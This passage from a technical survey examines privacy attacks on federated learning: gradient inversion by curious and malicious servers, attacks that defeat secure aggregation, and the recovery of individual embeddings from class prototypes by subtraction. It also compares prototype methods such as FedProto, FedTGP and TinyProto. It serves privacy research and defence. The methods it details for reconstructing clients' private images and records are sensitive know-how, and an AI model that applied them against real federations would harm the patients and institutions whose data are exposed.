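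This does not settle the question, as Valadi and colleagues acknowledge. A search would stay near its starting point if many images fitted the gradient, but it could also stay there if only one image fitted and the search could not reach it. Their attack also lacked FedLeak's two changes, so its failures are better evidence about standard gradient matching than about passive attacks in general. But counting equations is a poor guide to how much the gradients of different images differ. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, the gradient distance changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between pure noise and the true image, and the attack worked only with double-precision arithmetic.

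### Servers that shape the model

An attacker that can influence the model can use stronger attacks. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* studies clients that fine-tune a vision transformer with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. One typical setting cuts the number of gradient entries from about 21 million to 3.5 million. LoRA also freezes the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each image patch's position, so attacks tend to recover the right patches but put them in the wrong places.

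To get around this, the server adds trainable positional embeddings to every layer before training starts, so that their gradients reveal the layout. With one CIFAR-10 image per gradient, this raised the score of an image-generator attack from 15.8 to 25.9 dB. On 128 × 128 face photographs, the score rose from 11.7 to 19.5 dB. The gain was large for batches of four but small for batches of 16 and 32.

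When clients held 16 images each and took two to eight local steps, the attack reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB. An older attack, GradViT, reached about 14 dB without the extra embeddings, but its images were less similar to the originals by LPIPS.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* classifies this server as honest-but-curious because the server announces the architecture and the change slightly improves the model, raising accuracy on a dataset of cars from 84.4% to 85.0%. But a server that chooses an architecture to learn more from its clients does more than follow the protocol, so it falls somewhere between the passive and malicious servers in the other experiments.

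*ARES* assumes a malicious server that keeps the architecture but replaces the weights, so that most convolutional layers pass their input through unchanged and a fully connected layer separates the examples. Against a four-layer convolutional network with batches of 32 ImageNet pictures, the attack averaged 104.9 dB. This corresponds to an error of about 0.0015 on a 0–255 scale, which disappears when the pixel values are rounded. At a batch size of 256, the average was 41.6 dB. That average could combine near-perfect and failed reconstructions, since the attack cannot separate every example in a large batch.

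The table compares the main results. Valadi and colleagues report SSIM, so their scores can't be ranked against the others.

| Attack | Server | Network and images | Batch size | Local steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Passive | Swin-T, ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1 | 1 | SSIM 0.387 |
| Valadi and colleagues | Passive | Swin-T, ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 2 | 1 | SSIM 0.108 |
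| Valadi and colleagues | Passive | ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1 | 1 | SSIM 0.017 |
| Fan and colleagues | Passive | ResNet10, tissue slides, 224 × 224 | 64 | 1 | 16.1 dB |
| Fan and colleagues | Passive | ResNet10, tissue slides, 224 × 224 | 16 | 12 | 13.6 dB |
| *Breaking the Privacy Promise* | Chooses the architecture | ViT-Small with LoRA, faces, 128 × 128 | 1 | 1 | 19.5 dB |
| *Breaking the Privacy Promise* | Chooses the architecture | ViT-Small with LoRA, CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 or 8 | 2–8 | 13.1–13.6 dB |
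| *ARES* | Malicious | Four-layer network, ImageNet, 14,784 values per image | 32 | 1 | 104.9 dB |
| *ARES* | Malicious | Four-layer network, ImageNet, 14,784 values per image | 256 | 1 | 41.6 dB |

The images in the last two rows have about a tenth as many values as a 224 × 224 colour picture, which has 150,528. A model with the *ARES* weights would also be useless as a classifier, so a client could catch the attack by testing the model before training it. This check would not work in the first round if training starts from random weights, because a model that hasn't been tampered with would be useless then too.

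### Why the results disagree

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) write in another survey, *SoK*, that modern attacks still match gradients in much the same way as the 2019 original and differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker. This fits the largest gap in the table, between the malicious server, which gets near-perfect copies from batches of 32, and passive servers, which struggle with far smaller batches. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that a malicious server that added a layer to the network exactly recovered at least 60 of 64 test images at every batch size they tried, up to 64.

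Assumed labels cannot explain why Fan and colleagues succeeded where Valadi and colleagues failed, because only Valadi and colleagues gave their attacker the correct labels. Shared labels within a batch do matter, because images of one class produce similar gradients, which makes them hard to separate. In Guo and colleagues' tests on batches of four CIFAR-10 images, a standard attack scored 22.0 dB when all the labels were different and 14.0 dB when they were all the same.

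Fan and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. Clients with only one type of tissue were easier to attack than clients with all five (18.8 against 17.7 dB). This may be partly because they chose the most similar reconstruction, and a batch from one class offers more near-matches.

Leakage also depends on the stage of training. As a model learns, the gradients of different images become more alike, and Guo and colleagues found that this makes passive attacks less effective. FedLeak's score on batches of 64 tissue slides fell modestly, from 18.3 dB with random weights to 16.1 dB with pretrained ones, and Fan and colleagues saw little further change after the first few rounds. Some malicious attacks work better on a trained model. For example, one attack isolates a single image by making the model less confident about that image's class, and it benefits from a network that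 has already learned useful features.

The evidence on network size is contradictory. Guo and colleagues found that their standard attack did worse against a ResNet-50 with a single image than against the smaller ResNet-18 with a batch of 64. But FedLeak's score improved from 16.1 to 18.0 dB when the network grew from 10 layers to 34. A larger network gives the attacker more gradient entries but also makes the search harder, so it may protect clients against a weak search and expose them to a better one. Relying on a deep network for privacy would be unwise.

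Taking several local steps reduces leakage in both studies. When Guo and colleagues let clients train for one to five epochs on CIFAR-100, the standard attack scored 11.5 to 15.2 dB even when the server knew the client's settings and simulated its training, and 10.5 to 11.6 dB when the server treated the update as a single gradient. Xia and colleagues reached 23.9 dB after 250 local steps, but their networks had random weights and their attacker knew the labels, so this doesn't contradict the other results.

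The findings for images may not apply to other data either. Valadi and colleagues leave that question open. The attack by Diana and colleagues recovered complete tables of census records, but it needed a malicious server.

### What survives when images cannot be rebuilt

Labels leak more readily than images because the server can read them from the last layer's gradient, even when the encoder prevents it from reconstructing the images. For larger batches, FedLeak uses the relative size of that layer's gradients to estimate how many examples belong to each class.

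A label can also make a failed attack look successful. Guo and colleagues gave an image generator the correct label but replaced the client's gradient with random noise, and it still produced convincing pictures of the right class. The pictures revealed nothing about the client's particular images, though the label itself was real information.

Membership inference also needs less information than reconstruction, because the attacker already has the record and can compute its gradient. The simplest test would check whether this gradient points in the same direction as the client's. Measurements by Guo and colleagues suggest that this test would mostly detect the record's class. When four images in a batch shared a label, each one's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 with the batch's gradient. When the labels were all different, one image's similarity was −0.03, even though it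 was in the batch.

A useful membership attack therefore has to compare a record with non-members of the same class, and its success has to be measured at a low false-positive rate, for the reasons Carlini and colleagues give. Lowering the effective rank of updates may offer some protection. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which membership attacks became less successful as that rank fell.

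### How much noise do updates need?

Clipping a gradient to shorten it does little to hide an image, because most attacks rely on the gradient's direction. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, clipping alone left the reconstructions' SSIM at 0.77, compared with 0.79 for an undefended client. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each gradient entry reduced SSIM to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 reduced it to 0.03, but the model's accuracy fell as the noise increased.

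Differential privacy gives such noise a formal guarantee, but stopping reconstruction can take far less noise than a meaningful guarantee requires. When Fan and colleagues combined differential privacy with a defence that prunes part of the gradient, the FedLeak attack still recovered some content at ε = 1,000 but none at ε = 100. Even ε = 100 gives almost no formal protection, since it allows the probability of an output to change by up to a factor of e¹⁰⁰ when one example changes. Noise at that level can therefore defeat one reconstruction attack without ruling out membership inference or a better attack.

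The malicious server in *ARES* tolerated more noise, though the noise mechanism was different. At ε = 10, its reconstructions still averaged about 20 dB on batches of 32 ImageNet pictures. Stronger noise caused a large drop in training accuracy.

Other defences also reduce accuracy. Without them, increasing the number of local steps from one to twelve lowered FedLeak's score by almost 5 dB in Fan and colleagues' tests, while the tissue classifier's accuracy fell from about 90% to 85%. To lower the score to 10 dB, where Fan and colleagues consider the reconstruction meaningless, clients needed additional defences that left accuracy at around 50%.

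### What a peer can learn

With only two clients, hospital A can obtain hospital B's update by subtracting its own contribution from the average. It can then run any of the passive attacks above with the same chance of success as an honest-but-curious server.

Concern about leakage has already affected a real project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information, and that an attack might let one participant reconstruct the other's data. The providers did not extend the project. The data were patient tables, so evidence about leakage from images would not have resolved the concern.

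Reconstructing images is much harder when several clients' updates are combined. Fan and colleagues tested FedLeak on the combined update of several clients, each of which had taken twelve steps on batches of 16. Its performance dropped sharply with two clients, and it recovered nothing useful with three, whose combined update covered 576 images. In a federation of four equal hospitals, a curious hospital that subtracts its own contribution is left with the sum of the other three hospitals' updates. It may still learn which classes appear among them, but it can't tell which hospital holds which class.

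### Secure aggregation against a malicious server

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, as this peer does. Against a passive server, the FedLeak results suggest that even three clients per round may be enough to prevent recognisable reconstructions. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, the protocol added 702 seconds of computation per client in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for local training.

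A malicious server can keep the clients' contributions separate inside the sum. The LOKI attack does this by sending each client different weights. Suppose six channels feed a fully connected layer. The server sends hospital A a model with only channels 1–3 active, and hospital B one with only channels 4–6 active. A weight's gradient is its input multiplied by an error signal, so A's gradients are zero for the weights on channels 4–6, and B's are zero for those on 1–3. When the protocol adds the two updates, A's weight gradients remain intact on channels 1–3 and B's on channels 4–6.

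*ARES* combined this method with its own reconstruction step and attacked ten clients at once. Its reconstructions averaged 53.7 dB when the clients held 320 images in total and 51.9 dB when they held 640, compared with roughly 7 dB for LOKI. Another attack, Scale-MIA, sends every client the same model but needs some of the training data to build a decoder. It scored 27 to 29 dB in the *ARES* comparison, on total batches of 32 to 256 CIFAR-10 images.

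Labels are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, the server changes only a batch-normalisation layer, differently for each client, and then recovers every client's labels from the summed gradients with 100% accuracy.

The cryptography works as designed in all these attacks, since the server never sees an individual message. The attacks succeed because clients accept whatever model the server sends. If clients compared checksums of the model before training, they would notice if the server had sent them different versions. This would stop LOKI and the version of *ARES* built on it, but not an attack like Scale-MIA, in which the server sends every client the same malicious weights.

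## How do prototype-based methods work, and how much communication do they save?

A class prototype often has only 50 or 512 numbers, far fewer than a model update. Tan and colleagues designed FedProto mainly for federations whose clients differ from one another. Hospitals, for example, may diagnose different diseases or run different networks. A server cannot average the weights of networks with different shapes, but it can average their prototypes as long as every encoder produces vectors of the same length.

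### One round of FedProto

At the start of a round, each client has the global prototypes from the previous round. It trains its own encoder and classifier head on its own data to reduce

classification error + λ × Σ d(local prototype, global prototype).

Here d is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, the sum runs over the classes the client holds, and λ sets how strongly the global prototypes influence training.

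In the earlier example, hospital A's pneumonia prototype was (3, 1, 2), hospital B's was (7, 1, 2) and the global prototype was (4, 1, 2). The distance to the global prototype is 1 for A and 3 for B, so with λ = 1 the second term adds 1 to A's loss and 3 to B's. Each hospital can lower its loss by adjusting its encoder to map its pneumonia scans closer to (4, 1, 2), provided this does not increase the classification error too much. After one pass through its data, each hospital sends its new prototypes to the server.

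Accuracy depends on the strength of the pull, λ. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy rose sharply as Tan and colleagues increased λ from 0 to 1, then fell by about 6% at higher values. On CIFAR-10, the best value was 0.1.

The server then combines the prototypes for each class. The formula in the FedProto paper weights each client by its number of examples, then divides again by the number of clients that hold the class. For the two hospitals, this would shrink the weighted average from (4, 1, 2) to (2, 0.5, 1). The extra division is probably a mistake, since the paper's convergence proof leaves it out. *Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Sparse Prototypes in Resource-Constrained Environments* (Lee and Choi, 2026) reports that the FedProto code takes a plain average instead, which gives (5, 1, 2) and doesn't require clients to reveal how many examples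 they have.

To classify a new scan, a client computes its embedding and picks the class with the nearest prototype. Suppose the global prototypes are (4, 1, 2) for pneumonia and (0, 3, 1) for healthy scans, and the new scan's embedding is (3, 2, 2). The embedding is 1.4 from the pneumonia prototype and 3.3 from the healthy one, so the client predicts pneumonia. The classifier head helps train the encoder but is not used for prediction.

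### What FedProto saves

Tan and colleagues simulated 20 clients, each with a random selection of classes and about 100 training images per class. The table shows their results when clients had four classes on average. The third column is the total that all 20 clients upload in one round.

| Dataset | Method | Numbers uploaded per round | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Local training only | 0 | 0 | 93.4% |
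| MNIST digits | FedAvg | 430,000 | 150 | 94.3% |
| MNIST digits | FedProto | 4,000 | 100 | 96.8% |
| FEMNIST characters | Local training only | 0 | 0 | 91.2% |
| FEMNIST characters | FedAvg | 16 million | 300 | 91.4% |
| FEMNIST characters | FedProto | 4,000 | 120 | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Local training only | 0 | 0 | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | FedAvg | 235 million | 150 | 76.8% |
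| CIFAR-10 photographs | FedProto | 41,000 | 110 | 79.1% |

With FedProto on MNIST, 20 clients each send four prototypes of 50 numbers per round, or 4,000 numbers in total. With FedAvg, each client sends all 21,500 weights of a small network, for a total of 430,000. On CIFAR-10, each prototype has 512 numbers, so FedProto's clients send 40,960 numbers per round, while FedAvg's send 20 copies of a ResNet-18, or 235 million numbers. FedProto therefore uploads about 100 times less per round on MNIST and 5,700 times less on CIFAR-10. The ratio is larger on CIFAR-10 because a bigger encoder makes FedAvg's messages longer, while a prototype is only as long as the encoder's output. At four bytes per number, the CIFAR-10 clients would upload about 18 MB over the whole of training with FedProto and 141 GB with FedAvg.

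These figures exclude what the server sends back. In that direction, Lee and Choi count a global prototype for every class, including classes the client does not hold. On that basis, with ten classes, the saving falls to a factor of about 60 on MNIST and 3,300 on CIFAR-10.

The accuracies come from an easier task than telling all ten classes apart, because each client was tested only on images from its own few classes. This helps to explain why local training did so well on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 clients also started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, FedProto did not beat FedProx, which scored 79.2%. FedProx sends weights, as FedAvg does, but adds a penalty to stop clients drifting from the global model. FedProto's clearer advantage was consistency between clients. On MNIST, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.4 points, compared with 4.9 for FedAvg.

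### Later tests of FedProto

Other teams have found FedProto much weaker. In *FedTGP*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) spread eight architectures across 20 clients, from a four-layer network to a ResNet-152. On all four image datasets, when class proportions were skewed, FedProto scored lower than the five other methods they tested that allow mixed architectures. On CIFAR-100 it scored 36.3%, while the others scored between 38.7% and 41.5%. Tan and colleagues also mixed architectures, but theirs differed only in details such as the number of channels.

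Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame the averaging of client prototypes, which can shrink the distance between classes. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and client A's prototypes for two classes are 0 and 10, while client B's are 6 and 8. The averaged global prototypes are 3 and 9, which are only 6 apart, while client A's were 10 apart. The next round of training therefore pulls A's classes closer together.

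In FedTGP, the server trains the global prototypes instead of averaging the clients' prototypes. It moves each one towards the clients' prototypes for that class and away from their prototypes for other classes, with a margin based on how well the classes are already separated. Clients send the same class means as before, without example counts. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 36.3% to 46.9%. As the number of architectures grew from two to nine, FedProto's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 32.7%, while FedTGP's fell only from 49.8% to 48.1%.

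### When the saving shrinks

The size of a full set of prototypes grows with the number of classes and the length of each vector, because the set has one number per feature per class. The network's last layer, the classifier head, has one weight per feature per class, so sending prototypes takes about as much communication as sending that layer.

This matters when the last layer makes up most of the network. Lee and Choi give the example of ShuffleNet v2, a compact network for phones, with 1,000 classes. It has about 1.36 million weights, 1 million of them in the last layer. A client with examples of every class would save only about a quarter of its upload by switching to prototypes.

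Prototypes may not be the best use of bandwidth. In the same comparison, Lee and Choi's tests on CIFAR-100, FedProto exchanged 1.46 million numbers per round in both directions and reached 40.7% accuracy. LG-FedAvg, in which clients share only their classifier heads, exchanged 2 million and reached 45.0%. FedDistill, in which clients send their average class scores instead of average embeddings, exchanged 0.29 million and reached 44.4%.

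Lee and Choi's own method, TinyProto, compresses the prototypes. The server assigns each class a fixed set of positions, by default 50 out of 500, and chooses the sets to overlap as little as possible. Clients and server exchange only the entries at those positions and treat the rest as zero, which cuts communication by a factor of ten.

TinyProto also changes the weighting. Each client multiplies its prototype by its number of examples before sending it, the server takes a plain average, and the clients multiply the result by a constant. Without compression, hospital A would send 3 × (3, 1, 2) = (9, 3, 6) and hospital B would send (7, 1, 2). The average is (8, 2, 4), and multiplying it by a constant of 0.5 gives (4, 1, 2), the properly weighted prototype. TinyProto uses one constant for all classes, so the scale is not exact for every class.

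Lee and Choi argue that this hides the example counts from the server, but it probably does so poorly. Training pulls every client's prototype for a class towards the same target, so the unscaled prototypes should have similar lengths. A client with 300 examples would then send a vector about 100 times as long as one from a client with three, and the server could estimate the ratio of their example counts from the lengths.

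Adding TinyProto to FedTGP cut communication on CIFAR-100 from 1.46 million to 0.15 million numbers per round and raised accuracy from 45.3% to 47.9%. The accuracy gain came from the weighting, which alone raised accuracy to 47.3%, while compression alone lowered it to 43.5%. Adding TinyProto to FedProto raised accuracy from 17.8% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but lowered it from 39.9% to 36.3% on a dataset of flowers.

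A simpler way to reduce communication is to train encoders with shorter outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that FedTGP scored 46.3% on CIFAR-100 with prototypes of 64 numbers, almost the same as with 512. With the same reduction, FedProto's score fell more, from 36.3% to 30.7%.

### What later methods send

Many papers call their methods prototype-based even though clients send more than class means. What else the clients send affects both how much communication the method saves and what information an attacker can use.

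Some methods send several vectors per class, because a single mean can represent a varied class badly. *Taming Cross-Domain Representation Variance in Federated Prototype Learning with Heterogeneous Data Domains* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) presents FedPLVM, in which each client groups the embeddings of a class into clusters and sends the centre of each cluster. The clustering algorithm sets the number of clusters. In a test, five clients with 100 images of digits each produced about 101 centres in total, so each centre was an average of only about five images.

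The server then clusters these centres again and sends out about 21. Wang and colleagues present this second step partly as a privacy measure. It hides the original centres from other clients but not from the server, which has already received them. FedPLVM does not save communication compared with FedAvg, because every client also uploads its whole model in every round. It is more accurate than FedAvg, averaging 69.3% across the five kinds of digit image, against 59.4%.

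In MPFT, clients can even send the embeddings of individual images (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Federated Domain Adaptation with Multi-Domain Prototype-Based Federated Fine-Tuning*). Every client starts with the same public encoder, the image half of a model called CLIP. Each client sends the server either class means, cluster centres, or a random sample of its embeddings, all of which the paper calls prototypes. The server uses them to train an adapter, a small module that works on top of the encoder, and sends the adapter back. The process takes one round.

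At a sampling rate of 0.3, the server receives the embeddings and labels of 30% of a client's images. If the server has the rate, it can also estimate the size of each class, since 30 embeddings correspond to about 100 images. At the same rate, each cluster centre is the average of only about three images' embeddings.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested MPFT on 50 classes from DomainNet, with each client holding a different style of picture, such as paintings or sketches. The table shows each method's total communication and its accuracy on the client's own style and on the other clients' styles.

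| Method | Total communication | Own style | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training only | 0 | 86.1% | 73.6% |
| FedAvg | 144 MB | 73.5% | 79.0% |
| FedProto | 5.9 MB | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| MPFT, class means | 3.6 MB | 78.1% | 80.8% |
| MPFT, 30% of embeddings | 30.9 MB | 82.9% | 82.4% |

In MPFT, sending individual embeddings instead of means improved accuracy on the client's own style by almost five points, which gives clients an incentive to send the embeddings even though they reveal more. MPFT's saving over FedAvg is smaller than the saving in the FedProto paper because the FedAvg clients here exchanged only adapters. FedAvg used 24 rounds at 6 MB each, so most of MPFT's saving comes from finishing in one round. Even in the version of MPFT that communicates the least, the adapter that the server sends back accounts for most of the 3.6 MB transferred.

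In other methods, prototypes supplement an ordinary model update. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes ReBaFL, which uses prototypes to make up for classes that a client lacks. Suppose a hospital has pneumonia scans but no tuberculosis scans. One of its pneumonia embeddings is (4, 1, 1), which differs from its pneumonia prototype, (3, 1, 2), by (1, 0, −1). If the global tuberculosis prototype is (0, 5, 3), the hospital adds the difference to get (1, 5, 2) and trains its classifier head on this as an artificial tuberculosis example. Combined with a change to the loss function, such examples raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.8% to 58.5%, but used alone they slightly lowered it.

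A ReBaFL client computes its prototypes after local training and sends them in the same message as its weight changes, so the server can obtain the exact encoder that produced the prototypes. *Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFedCL, in which clients also send encoder weights and prototypes, along with a confidence score for each class. The score depends partly on how many examples the client has, so it gives the server some information about class sizes.

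*FedHide* (2024) covers clients that each hold a single class, so a client's prototype describes all of its data. Each client sends a mixture of its true prototype and the average of that prototype's nearest neighbours. The prototypes are vectors learned during training, so they need not be class averages.

The next table groups the methods by what the clients send. The last column shows who has the encoder, which an attacker needs to test candidate images.

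| Method | What leaves the client | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| FedProto | One mean per class, plus example counts if the server weights by them | Private, though it may start from a public one |
| FedTGP | One mean per class | Private |
| TinyProto | Some entries of each class mean, multiplied by the example count | Private |
| MPFT | Class means, cluster centres or individual embeddings | Public |
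| FedPLVM | Several cluster centres per class and the whole model | Shared with the server |
| ReBaFL | One mean per class and the model update | Shared with the server |
| CAFedCL | One mean per class, encoder weights and confidence scores | Shared with the server |

Only the first four methods replace the model update with prototypes. Clients that use any of the last three send both, so the server can do everything it could with the update alone, and the prototypes give it additional information.

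### What clients give up

When clients send only prototypes, they do not train a shared encoder. Each client trains its own encoder on its own images, and the other clients influence that encoder only through one target point per class. A hospital with 100 scans therefore cannot reuse the visual features learned at a hospital with 10,000 scans, which it could do with FedAvg.

On DomainNet, FedProto did worse than local training on both the client's own style and other styles, while FedAvg beat local training by more than five points on other styles. On PACS, a smaller dataset of the same kind, FedProto raised accuracy on other styles from 65.5% to 86.3%, but FedAvg reached 97.3%.

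Prototype methods also lose their accuracy advantage as the clients' data become more alike. When Zhang, Duan and colleagues replaced half of each client's DomainNet images with pictures in another style, accuracy on other styles fell from 80.8% to 77.8% for MPFT with class means and rose from 79.0% to 80.9% for FedAvg. Lee and Choi saw a similar change when they varied how unevenly the CIFAR-100 classes were spread across clients. FedTGP beat LG-FedAvg by one point when the split was extremely uneven and trailed it by 1.5 points when the split was more balanced. Averaging weights works poorly when the clients' updates conflict, and much of the accuracy advantage of prototypes seems to come from avoiding that problem.

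MPFT starts with a good public encoder instead of training one, so its results depend on how well that encoder already handles the clients' images, as Zhang, Duan and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP was trained on web images, so its success with paintings and sketches is only weak evidence that it will work on chest scans.

Prototypes can also be inaccurate for rare classes. Wu and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a prototype is at most σ²/n, where σ² measures the spread of the class's embeddings and n is the number of examples. For the same spread, this limit is 25 times higher for a class with four examples than for one with 100. The error can persist because the server mixes the inaccurate prototype into the global one, which every client then trains towards in the next round.

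### FedProto's privacy claims

Tan and colleagues claim that prototypes protect data naturally, because averaging low-dimensional embeddings is "an irreversible process", and that "attackers cannot reconstruct raw data from prototypes without the access to local models". They report no attack that would test either claim. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeat the first claim for FedTGP and add that it prevents inversion attacks.

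The second claim applies only if the attacker does not have the encoder. In MPFT, anyone can download the encoder, and in FedPLVM, ReBaFL and CAFedCL, the clients send it to the server. Even in FedProto's CIFAR-10 experiment, the clients' encoders started from ImageNet weights.

The first claim holds only when there are several embeddings to average. Hospital B had only one pneumonia scan, so its prototype was that scan's embedding. Xu and colleagues, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues, attacked their own methods to test a separate question, whether an attacker can recover an image from its embedding.

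## What can be inferred from a class prototype in principle?

Tan and colleagues call averaging irreversible. For a large class, this is true in the sense that nobody can recover all the images from their prototype. The CIFAR-10 clients in their experiments had about 100 images per class. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so an attacker would have to recover about 307,200 values from the prototype's 512. The images take up about 300 kB and the prototype 2 kB, and no algorithm can recover 300 kB of arbitrary data from 2 kB.

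Computing a prototype loses information about the individual images in two steps. The encoder maps each image from 3,072 values to 512, so many different images share an embedding. Averaging then discards the differences between the embeddings. Hospital A's pneumonia prototype was (3, 1, 2), but three quite different scans, with the embeddings (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (7, 1, 4), would have given the same prototype.

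This argument applies only to complete recovery. In *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues call protection against complete reconstruction "a very low barrier for a privacy mechanism". Patients would also object if an attacker recovered one scan out of 100, or confirmed that one person was among the 100, and neither requires recovering 307,200 values. Pixel counts also overstate the difficulty of the attack, because almost all combinations of pixel values look like static and the attacker can ignore them.

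The argument also applies only to a single prototype. Over the 110 rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiment, a client would send 56,320 numbers for each class. For a class with ten images, that is more than the 30,720 pixel values, so counting values no longer rules out recovery. However, much of the information in these numbers is repeated because the encoder changes gradually, and the numbers help only an attacker who has the encoder from each round.

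### Classes with one example

Averaging gives no protection to a class with one example, such as hospital B's pneumonia class. The problem is milder when a client has only a few examples of a class, but Sk, Hossain and Shawon (2026) warn in *FedDP-PALD* that the prototype may still expose information about individual records.

Some methods average small groups of examples by design, as FedPLVM does with its cluster centres. *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoFSSL, a method for clients whose data are mostly unlabelled. Each prototype averages only the labelled examples of a class, and a client may have very few of those.

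An attacker who has the encoder can try to turn an embedding back into an image by searching for one that fits. This works like gradient matching, with the embedding in place of the gradient. The attacker looks for the candidate x′ that minimises

‖f(x′) − p‖² + λR(x′).

Here f is the encoder, p is the prototype, and R again penalises candidates that do not look like images.

Suppose an image has three pixels, and a toy encoder outputs the sum of the first two and the value of the third. The image (2, 3, 1) has the embedding (5, 1), but so does every other image whose first two pixels add up to 5 and whose third is 1, such as (5, 0, 1). An attacker using an image prior that favours similar neighbouring pixels would reconstruct (2.5, 2.5, 1). This is close to the original, but the attacker has no evidence for how the 5 divides between the two pixels. A real encoder also discards detail, but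 not necessarily the detail that identifies a patient. For example, the shape of a patient's collarbone is of little use for classifying pneumonia, but training does not necessarily remove it from the embedding.

The other approach is to train a decoder. The attacker runs public images through the encoder and trains the decoder to predict each image from its embedding. After that, each attack takes a single pass through the decoder.

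*Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (Hashimoto, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) tested image reconstruction on a system in which devices exchange embeddings of 256 numbers to classify images together. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions had an SSIM below 0.17 and a root-mean-square error of 0.20 to 0.23 on a 0–1 scale, equivalent to a PSNR of about 13 or 14 dB. None clearly showed what was in the original image.

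This is only weak evidence that embeddings are safe. Hashimoto and colleagues trained one simple decoder to minimise squared pixel error. When several images fit an embedding, such a decoder does best by predicting their average, which is blurry. Extra layers had also adjusted the embeddings to align them across devices. This may have removed detail, although reconstructions from the embeddings before those layers were also poor.

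Both approaches will also produce an image from the average of many embeddings, but that image may not resemble any of the originals unless the class is made up of near-duplicates. If a hospital has five similar scans of one patient and no others in the class, the average will be close to all five embeddings. The number of different patients therefore matters more than the number of scans.

### Comparing prototypes before and after a change

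A large class protects its members less if the client sends a new prototype whenever its data change. Suppose hospital A adds a fourth pneumonia scan, its encoder stays the same, and its prototype moves from (3, 1, 2) to (4, 2, 2). The four embeddings must add up to 4 × (4, 2, 2) = (16, 8, 8), and the first three added up to 3 × (3, 1, 2) = (9, 3, 6). The difference, (7, 5, 2), is the embedding of the new scan. In general, with n examples after the addition,

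new embedding = n × new prototype − (n − 1) × old prototype.

The server can then try to invert this embedding as if the class had only one example.

Deletions are just as revealing. If a patient withdraws consent and hospital A removes the scan with embedding (2, 0, 4), the prototype changes from (3, 1, 2), the mean of three embeddings, to (3.5, 1.5, 1), the mean of the remaining two. The server can then recover the removed scan's embedding by computing 3 × (3, 1, 2) − 2 × (3.5, 1.5, 1) = (2, 0, 4).

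If several scans arrive together, the same subtraction gives their average. A hospital that adds five scans to a class of 1,000 reveals the average of those five, even though the existing class is large. *Reconstructing Genotypes in Private Genomic Databases from Genetic Risk Scores* warns of a similar problem in genetic databases. It recommends that researchers include the same participants in every analysis of a dataset, because comparing two analyses can expose someone who took part in only one.

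The attacker does not always need the exact count. The formula is equivalent to adding n times the change in the prototype to the old prototype. In the example, the change is (1, 1, 0), so a guess of n = 4 gives (7, 5, 2) and a guess of n = 5 gives (8, 6, 2). An attacker with the encoder can try several counts and see which result looks most like a real embedding.

Rounding matters more as the class grows, because the formula multiplies any error by n. For a class of 1,000, rounding could shift an entry near 3 by about 2 if values are sent as 16-bit numbers, but by only about 0.0002 with the usual 32-bit numbers.

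Changes to the encoder have a similar effect. If training between the two rounds adds 0.1 to the first entry of every embedding, the new prototype is (4.1, 2, 2), and the formula gives (7.4, 5, 2) instead of the correct (7.1, 5, 2). The error is three times the shift because the embeddings of the three old scans shifted too. With 100 scans, 99 of them old, the error would be 99 times the shift.

FedProto's clients retrain their encoders every round, so this attack would rarely work well against them. It is a greater threat when clients use a fixed public encoder, as in MPFT. MPFT runs only once, but a hospital that repeated it every month with new patients would be exposed.

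### What a peer can subtract

A peer can use subtraction without waiting for the data to change. In the earlier two-hospital example, hospital A had to know the 3:1 weighting to recover hospital B's prototype. FedProto's code takes a plain average, so hospital A needs no counts. It doubles the global prototype, (5, 1, 2), and subtracts its own, (3, 1, 2), to get hospital B's, (7, 1, 2).

How much an averaged prototype reveals about one client depends on how many clients hold the class, not how many are in the federation. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with 20 clients and ten classes, each client held four classes on average, so about eight clients held each class. A client that removed its own share would be left with an average over about seven others. But if 20 hospitals train together and only two treat a certain rare disease, those two can recover each other's prototypes for it.

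If only one hospital has patients with the disease, the global prototype is that hospital's own prototype. The server sends it to every hospital, so the others don't need to subtract anything to obtain it.

Client dropouts can also remove the protection that a third client provides. Suppose hospitals A, B and C all hold a class, and C misses one round. Hospital A can recover B's prototype from that round's average. It can then subtract its own prototype and B's from three times the previous average to get C's. The result for C is exact only if the encoders have not changed between the rounds. Clients that collude can also subtract their combined contributions from the average, which leaves fewer unknown prototypes mixed together.

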